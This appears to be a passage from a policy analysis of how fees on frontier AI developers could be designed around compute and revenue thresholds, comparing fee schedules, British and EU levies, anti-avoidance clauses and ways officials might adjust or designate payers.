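Delaying the crossing saves a company's owners little under the Sanders tax, although far more money is at stake. The tax takes half of the company's equity no matter when it crosses the threshold. If the company reinvests all its profit, its owners end up with half of the same business whether it crosses in 2028 or 2029. Waiting does let them keep control for longer, and Congress might repeal the tax in the meantime. Under a yearly fee, by contrast, a year of delay permanently saves that year's fee.

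### Using less compute without trying to avoid anything

A developer may stay below a compute threshold simply because it no longer needs to cross it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first main model in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

New ways of training models to reason had made a small amount of later training extremely productive. In Epoch AI's rough example, $200 million of initial training followed by $2 million of later training with older methods gave about the same performance as $20 million of initial training followed by $2 million with the new methods. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data, and OpenAI was in a hurry because competitors were gaining on it. Epoch AI's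 Josh You said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a rival model from Anthropic.

No AI levy was in force, so OpenAI had no fee to avoid. It wasn't cutting back overall either. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and expected its next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Under a levy, the same sequence of one model above the threshold, then a smaller one, then a larger one could easily look like staging to avoid the fee.

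The same is true of successive updates. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and improved them for 18 months through later training alone.

#### How fast the need for compute falls

Estimates of these efficiency gains differ widely:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found that the compute needed for a given result falls about 1.6-fold a year if the data and model size stay fixed.
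- *The Price of Progress* put the gain at about threefold, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware from the prices of open models.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrived at sixfold, but its results ran from no gain at all to fiftyfold.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold.
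- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the cheapest model to reach each level of ability so far, so its figure fits developers that are catching up.

Each rate implies a different wait before a model that now needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations would fit under New York's line.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 10 months |
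| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 4½ months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 12 weeks |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 9 weeks |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 5 weeks |

The waits may be too short for a developer that stops increasing its compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 came from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which current language models use. In the paper's experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer that kept its training runs the same size would not have seen that increase. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also concludes that the apparent progress would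 have been much smaller without growing compute.

The evidence is thin at the scale that matters here. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extended their results to 10^23, which is still a thousandth of New York's threshold. Epoch AI also thinks better data explains much of the progress, and a developer can use better data without a larger training run.

Even with large efficiency gains, a developer that kept its training compute at the threshold would fall behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put growth in the largest models' training compute at about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples every year, the effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) of rivals on this trend grows fifteenfold a year, while that of the developer at the threshold only triples. If each doubling of effective compute raises ability by the same amount, the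 developer improves at about 40% of its rivals' speed. It would improve at 59% of their speed if efficiency rose tenfold a year, and at 23% if efficiency rose 1.6-fold.

### Telling staging from ordinary progress

New York doesn't have to prove why a developer stayed under a threshold. The phrase "intends to use" refers to how much compute the developer plans to use, not to whether it hopes to avoid a fee, and the revenue test doesn't depend on intent. Motive matters to researchers studying whether the levy changes behaviour, and it would matter to the state if lawmakers added a rule against artificial delays.

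A model's size is weak evidence that its developer meant to stay under the threshold. Suppose that, out of 200 training runs, developers deliberately stop ten within 5% below the threshold, and a tenth of the other 190 end there by chance. Of the 29 runs just under the threshold, only about a third would be deliberate.

Whether and when a developer resumes the run is more informative. If all ten of the deliberate stoppers resume the same run soon after the state sends out its bills, and only one of the other 19 does, then ten of the eleven resumed runs were stopped deliberately. These proportions are invented, and nobody knows how often developers pause large runs for ordinary reasons. The state could begin to find out by asking every frontier developer for the start, pause and restart dates of its largest runs.

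Internal forecasts would be better evidence still. Developers usually predict how much a model will improve with more training. If the forecast showed that the next 20% of compute was well worth its cost, and the developer had the chips available but stopped anyway, efficiency would not explain the decision. This method can't detect a 1% cut in compute, because the developer loses almost nothing by making it.

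Postponed sales should be easier to recognise. A regulator could compare December and January sales with those of earlier years, and check whether customers or the developer proposed the later start dates. Business customers often begin contracts on 1 January for budget reasons, so a busy January alone does not prove that sales were postponed. But if a new clause moved many contracts from mid-December to January in the one year when the developer was about to pass $500 million, it would be hard to explain except as an attempt to delay the crossing.

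## Fee designs that leave less to gain

Grouping rules, compute counts and checks on postponed sales are meant to catch developers that have avoided a size threshold. Lawmakers can also reduce the gain from avoiding it by changing how the fee rises with size, which measures trigger the fee and who can move the threshold.

### Five ways to raise $12 million

Suppose a regulator needs $12 million a year and supervises four developers, with revenues of $490 million, $510 million, $2 billion and $40 billion. All four have trained frontier models, so only the $500 million revenue line decides who pays. The regulator could use any of five schedules:

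1. **Equal shares.** Every developer above the line pays the same amount.
2. **Fixed bands.** A developer pays $0.5 million if its revenue is between $500 million and $1 billion, $1.5 million if it is between $1 billion and $10 billion, and $10 million above that.
3. **A percentage of all revenue.** A developer above the line pays 0.0282% of its whole revenue, including the first $500 million.
4. **A percentage of the excess.** A developer pays 0.0293% of its revenue above $500 million.
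5. **A phased-in flat fee.** Every developer above $1 billion pays the same amount. Between $500 million and $1 billion, the fee rises steadily from zero to that amount.

| Schedule | $490 million | $510 million | $2 billion | $40 billion | Jump at $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0 | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Fixed bands | 0 | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $10 million | $500,000 |
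| Percentage of all revenue | 0 | $144,000 | $565,000 | $11.29 million | $141,000 |
| Percentage of the excess | 0 | $2,900 | $439,000 | $11.56 million | None |
| Phased-in flat fee | 0 | $119,000 | $5.94 million | $5.94 million | None |

At a 20% margin, the developer with $510 million in sales earned $2 million in profit on its last $10 million. Under equal shares, those sales cost it $4 million in fees, so it would have been better off staying at the threshold. It would have gained by crossing the threshold under any of the other schedules.

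Other developers have to pay what the smallest payer saves. Under the two percentage schedules, the largest developer pays it. Its bill almost triples, to about 95% of the total, but is still less than 0.03% of its revenue. Under the phased-in fee, the developer with $2 billion loses most. It pays nearly 50% more than under equal shares, and its fee is 20 times as large a share of revenue as the largest developer's.

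Fixed bands shrink the first jump in the fee but add others. In this example, the fee rises by $8.5 million at $10 billion, creating a dominated region $42.5 million wide, twice the width of the one above $500 million under equal shares.

The last two schedules have no jump, but the fee still rises with revenue. In the phase-in range, each extra dollar of revenue adds 1.2 cents to the fee, or about 6% of the profit on that dollar. A fee set as a percentage of the excess takes only about 0.15% of that profit. Pakistani wage earners hardly reacted to kinks far steeper than this.

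A percentage also gives developers a reason to understate their revenue, some more than others. Under the third schedule, the developer with $2 billion would save about $275,000 by hiding $1 billion of its revenue. The largest developer would save only $17,000 by hiding that amount, because it pays nearly the whole bill whatever it declares.

### Fixed fees in Britain

Britain funds work against money laundering through a levy with fixed bands. Banks, accountants, casinos and other businesses covered by Britain's money-laundering rules pay according to their UK revenue. *Economic Crime Levy*, a government policy paper updated in January 2026, sets the fees that apply from April 2026.

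| UK revenue | Yearly fee | Share of revenue at the bottom of the band | Share at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.2 million to £36 million | £10,200 | 0.1% | 0.028% |
| £36 million to £500 million | £36,000 | 0.1% | 0.007% |
| £500 million to £1 billion | £500,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Above £1 billion | £1 million | 0.1% | No upper limit |

The government wants no business to pay more than 0.1% of its revenue, and it has set each fee at that share of the lowest revenue in the band. This ceiling limits every jump, but a company that crosses £500 million still pays almost 14 times as much as before. At a 20% margin, the extra £464,000 creates a dominated region about £2.3 million wide.

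Before the levy began, some businesses told HM Treasury that they preferred a percentage charge, because bands would create "cliff-edges" and tempt companies to keep their revenue in a lower band. Others expected groups to spread revenue across several companies. *Economic Crime (Anti-Money Laundering) Levy* (2021), the Treasury's response to the public consultation, reports both concerns. The Treasury chose fixed fees because they were simpler and more predictable, and it charged each company separately. A group with two regulated companies that earn £450 million each therefore pays £72,000, while a single company that earns £900 million pays £500,000.

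The fees have been less predictable than the Treasury hoped. The levy was supposed to raise £100 million a year but brought in £89.7 million in its first year, according to HM Treasury's *Economic Crime Levy Report 2024-25* (2026). Officials forecast £83 million for the second year, so departments cut or delayed recruitment, but receipts came to £96.9 million. The fee for companies above £1 billion has risen from £250,000 to £500,000 and then to £1 million. Under New York's method, the state always recovers its costs, but a developer can't know its share until the state knows who else is paying.

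There is no good evidence yet on whether companies are gaming the bands. From the first year to the second, the number of payers above £1 billion fell from 112 to 109, while the number in the band below rose from 1,396 to 1,450. A few companies may have held their revenue down, but ordinary changes in sales or a merger could easily explain a fall of three. The published counts also don't show how many companies are just below £1 billion. The £500 million line is too new to have produced any data, because companies pay a year in arrears. The government has promised a review by the end of 2027, when it will have at most one round of payments under that line to examine.

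### A percentage of worldwide revenue

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, uses the third schedule to pay for its supervision of online services. According to *Online safety fees* (2025), Ofcom divides its costs by the combined qualifying revenue of all payers and charges each payer the resulting percentage of its own qualifying revenue. Qualifying revenue is worldwide revenue from the parts of a service that show users' posts, search results or pornography. Companies start to pay when their qualifying revenue reaches £250 million.

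Ofcom's fee jumps only slightly at the threshold. Mondaq reported an early estimate of 0.02%, or about £50,000 at the threshold, and SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025) gave a later range of 0.02% to 0.03%. At the lower rate and a 20% profit margin, the dominated region, where a firm would make more profit by staying below the threshold, is only £250,000 wide.

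An exemption for companies with less than £10 million in qualifying revenue from UK users creates a much bigger jump. Kendall (2025), in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, said the government intended the threshold and the exemption to spare small services and encourage companies to enter the British market. But a foreign company with £10 billion in worldwide revenue would owe £2 million as soon as its UK revenue reached £10 million. At a 20% margin, the profit from further UK sales would not make up for the fee until its UK revenue reached £20 million. New York would create the same problem if it charged developers on worldwide revenue but exempted those with few customers in the state.

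Companies had little chance to plan around Ofcom's first charge, because it depended on 2024 revenue and the consultation that proposed the £250 million threshold didn't close until January 2025. By contrast, New York's first size test uses 2026 revenue, and the governor signed the final law in March 2026.

#### Disputes over what counts

More than 40 companies notified Ofcom that they owed the first year's fee. Ofcom had to use its legal powers to get more information from some of them. Some had not provided the recommended evidence or explained why they departed from the guidance. Ofcom reminded companies to show how they divided revenue between regulated and other activities, and to explain any difference from their published accounts. These gaps show how much checking a narrow definition of revenue requires, though they are not proof of gaming.

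HM Treasury counted all UK revenue in its levy on businesses covered by the money-laundering rules. Most businesses wanted it to count only revenue from the activities those rules cover, but the Treasury decided that such figures would be too hard to verify. New York's size test likewise uses a group's total revenue, which is easy to check. If the state also divided its costs by total revenue, a conglomerate with $400 billion in revenue and one small AI laboratory would pay ten times as much as an AI company with $40 billion. Charging on AI revenue would be fairer, but the state would have to decide how much of a search engine's or phone maker's income comes from AI.

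Meta asked the High Court in London to limit the revenue that Ofcom counts for fees and maximum fines. It wants the calculation based on UK revenue. *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Meta's argument that companies like it could bear "the vast majority of Ofcom's costs" although the online safety law covers many services. Ofcom replied that it had "struck a careful balance". The ruling was still pending on 1 November 2026, according to InternetUA's *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора* (2026).

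Meta is probably right about who pays, since a percentage fee puts most of the cost on the largest companies. Whether that is unfair depends on what the fee is for. If Ofcom's work grows in proportion to a company's size, the result is reasonable. If supervising Meta takes only twice as much work as supervising a company a hundredth of its size, Meta is also paying for the supervision of other companies.

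### The EU's user-based fee

The EU's Digital Services Act charges the largest platforms and search engines according to their number of EU users, but caps each provider's yearly fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year. A company with €10 billion in net income pays at most €5 million, and one that made a loss pays nothing, however many users it has.

A profit threshold would work poorly in a levy on AI developers. A laboratory that spends more on training than it earns could be among the largest in the world and still owe nothing, without doing anything to avoid the threshold.

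Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The European Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions, but the Act required it to do so in a delegated act, a more formal kind of regulation. The court did not reject the fee itself, and it kept the decisions in effect for up to twelve months so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

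New York's statute doesn't specify how to divide the cost either. If the state first announced its method in the bills it sent to developers, a developer might challenge them on similar grounds. Adopting the method as a formal rule beforehand would be safer, and would also let a developer near the size threshold work out what crossing it would cost.

### Joint and alternative triggers

A fee can also depend on more than one measure of size, each with its own threshold. Under a joint test, a developer owes the fee only if it is over every threshold, so it can escape by getting under whichever one is cheapest to avoid. Under an alternative test, being over any one threshold is enough to owe the fee, so the developer has to get under all of them to escape.

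Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue is about to train its first model above 10^26 operations, using 1.01 × 10^26. On the earlier assumptions, trimming the run by 1% would cost it $11,000, while cutting its revenue to $500 million would cost it $300 million in profit. If the fee applies only to companies above both thresholds (a joint test), the company can escape it for $11,000. Nvidia escaped the first US export rule in the same way, by getting under one of two thresholds. If the fee applies to companies above either threshold (an alternative test), the company has to make both cuts, at a cost of just over $300 million.

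New York uses a joint test of compute and revenue. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives adds a third condition, spending on AI development, which gives developers a third way to avoid coverage. Under Anthropic's proposal, which Quartz also describes, a developer must exceed the compute threshold and either of two financial thresholds to be covered.

A developer can therefore still escape Anthropic's proposal by limiting compute alone, but a low compute threshold makes a joint test much harder to avoid. The proposal's threshold is much lower, at 10^25 operations, so a developer that planned a run of 10^26 would have to cut it by 90%, at a net cost of about $310 million on the earlier assumptions.

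*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of at least $100 million spent on training in the past year. A run of that size costs roughly $140 million to $510 million at the rental prices used earlier, so a developer that completes one within a year will normally meet both conditions. A developer could stay under the spending threshold by stretching the run over several years, but the model would probably be out of date when finished.

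The table applies these rules to three invented companies whose yearly figures have been steady for three years:

- A conglomerate earns $2 billion from AI and spends $5 billion on developing it, but has kept its largest model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.
- A research laboratory has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It spends $1.5 billion a year, mostly on training, and sells nothing.
- An app company has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It earns $600 million and spends $300 million, mostly on training.

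| Rule | Conglomerate | Research laboratory | App company |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| ARI's plan | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Invented alternative test: 10^26 operations or $1 billion in yearly AI spending | Covered | Covered | Covered |

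The House bill misses the app company because it spends only $900 million in 36 months, and the bill requires $1 billion.

A levy that applies to companies meeting either of two tests can cover too many of them. If New York charged any company with more than 10^26 operations or more than $500 million in revenue, it would have to charge large supermarket chains because of their revenue. Even a test of AI spending could cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software and has never trained a frontier model. A non-profit laboratory with no sales would have to pay if it exceeded the compute threshold.

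Casper and colleagues favour independent thresholds for cost and compute, partly because developers can trade one for the other. For example, they can replace human-written data, which is expensive but needs no training compute, with machine-generated data. Anthropic's structure is probably the best compromise. Its compute threshold excludes supermarkets and most carmakers, while its alternative money thresholds prevent a developer from escaping just by having few sales.

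### Moving the fee away from the duties

New York's fee and its heavier safety duties start at the same revenue, but a company that stays just under the threshold for either of the two British charges saves only the fee, because its regulatory duties still apply. In 2021 the Treasury estimated that about 90,000 businesses were under the money-laundering rules and that only about 4,000 were large enough to pay the levy. Many online services also have safety duties without owing Ofcom a fee.

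Setting separate thresholds for the fee and the duties has limited benefit, because it makes the largest jump in cost smaller but gives a growing developer two thresholds to avoid. Suppose a developer's equal share of the fee is $2 million and the duties cost another $800,000. If both start at $500 million, the dominated region is $14 million wide at a 20% margin. If the duties start at $500 million and the fee at $1 billion, there are two dominated regions, $4 million and $10 million wide.

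Separate thresholds would work better if a nominal fee started well below the revenue at which the duties begin. New York could charge every frontier developer $5,000 to register and require it to report its revenue and affiliates. The state would then know which companies were approaching $500 million in revenue and could easily notice if one suddenly stopped growing near that threshold. Small developers would have one more form to file, but they already have to report safety incidents.

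The duties would still begin all at once, and in Finland mainly the paperwork kept small firms below the VAT threshold. Lawmakers could phase in the duties too, as the House bill does by reserving continuous outside verification for its upper tier. Each extra stage makes the law harder to follow, and a dangerous developer with few sales would face the strictest checks later.

### Averages and anti-avoidance clauses

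Averaging sales over several years makes it harder for a firm to stay under a threshold by moving sales from one year to the next. If a law used a three-year average, moving $30 million from December to January would reduce the earlier year's figure by only $10 million. But because an average lags behind growth, it suits firms with steady sales better than firms that double in size every year.

A general anti-avoidance clause lets an authority disregard arrangements a company made to stay under a size threshold. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, bars companies from splitting their services to get around its thresholds. A similar rule in New York could cover the sales spin-off described earlier, and contracts that delay the start of a service from December to January for no commercial reason.

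Such a clause should not apply to a developer that actually trains a smaller model or sells less. The law exempts companies below the threshold, and a company that is really below it has not misrepresented anything. The state would also have to guess at a developer's plans to decide whether it would have trained a larger model without the fee.

The clause's main drawback is uncertainty. Companies restructure for many reasons, and they would not know whether an official might later decide that the real reason was to avoid the fee. A dispute could easily cost both sides more than a $2 million fee. The clause would be more predictable if it applied only to arrangements with no substantial business purpose, required the state to prove its case and let companies ask for a ruling in advance. It also needs a penalty, because a company that only has to pay the original fee when caught loses little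 by trying. According to Quartz, Anthropic proposes penalties that depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

### Naming the payers

Lawmakers could let an official designate each payer by name. A company then couldn't count on avoiding the levy by staying 1% below a size threshold, because the official could include it anyway. Naming each payer would be impractical for a tax on a million companies, but there are only about ten frontier developers.

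The EU already combines thresholds with designation. The Digital Markets Act presumes that platforms above certain sizes need regulation, but lets the European Commission designate smaller ones too. In April 2024, after an investigation of about eight months, the Commission designated Apple's iPadOS although it was below the thresholds. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a similar power over capable models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

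Designation gives officials a lot of power. An official who can add a company to the list might also leave off a favoured one, or threaten to add a critic. A small developer would find it harder to predict whether it will have to pay, and this uncertainty might worry investors more than the fee itself.

New York could limit these risks by keeping its automatic test for companies above the thresholds and using designation only for those below. The statute would have to list the grounds for designation, such as having a model as capable as those of existing payers or having recently split from an existing payer. The office would publish its reasons, give notice and allow an appeal. With those limits, designating the developer of a capable model trained with just under 10^26 operations is better than investigating why the developer stopped there.

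### Lines that officials can move

Inflation gradually lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold. At 3% inflation, $500 million will buy in ten years what about $370 million buys today. Lawmakers can correct this with an automatic adjustment that companies can calculate for themselves. The compute threshold is harder to adjust, because estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient differ too much for any formula to be reliable.

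The House bill lets an official raise its thresholds but not lower them. It also directs the official to set each threshold at the level that best covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". These provisions would conflict if better methods let developers build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, because the official would be required to lower the threshold but prohibited from doing so.

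The restriction protects small developers, since no official can suddenly bring them under the law. But it also rules out the kind of tightening that followed Nvidia's redesign. Congress could partly address both concerns by letting the official lower the threshold to a set minimum, such as 3 × 10^25, and requiring a published analysis.

Under the House bill, a change to the threshold takes effect at least 180 days after publication. That is fair to companies, but it gives them time to finish a training run of two or three months. If the official could lower the threshold, developers might rush to complete large runs before the change. Because the bill covers a company that "has trained" a frontier model, Congress would need to state whether that includes models finished under the old threshold.

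Deciding how often to review the threshold involves a similar compromise. The House bill requires a review at least every two years. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability could fall ninefold between reviews. Casper and colleagues suggest quarterly or half-yearly updates, which would track the technology better but make it hard to plan a training run. ARI would require the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle, adjust it as compute becomes a worse guide to capability, and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. Developers could then no longer avoid the fee by using less compute, but they might try to score badly on capability tests instead.

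### The case for a flat fee

A flat fee has advantages. The state needs to know only whether each developer is above the line, not by how much, so a developer with $40 billion in revenue gains nothing by arguing that the figure was really $38 billion. Reading a safety framework may also take as much work for a company with $510 million in revenue as for one with $40 billion, in which case equal shares match the cost of supervision fairly well.

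Equal shares also spread the regulator's income more evenly. In the example at the start, a percentage fee would make one company responsible for about 95% of the budget. The regulator might hesitate to upset that company, and might have to stop hiring if it sued or refused to pay. If the three payers owed equal shares, the regulator would lose a third of its budget when one of them withheld payment.

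The incentive to avoid a flat fee is also weak while the fee is small, because a fast-growing developer soon grows past the dominated region. With a $2 million fee, a complicated schedule would cost more to run than the state could hope to recover from the one or two developers that might otherwise stay below the threshold. A flat fee of $50 million would be hard to defend.

New York could keep equal shares and add Britain's cap of 0.1% of revenue. In the example, the developer with $510 million would pay $510,000 instead of $4 million, the one with $2 billion would pay $2 million, and the largest would cover the remaining $9.5 million. The jump in the fee at the threshold would fall from $4 million to $500,000. Only developers that asked for the lower amount would have to prove their revenue.
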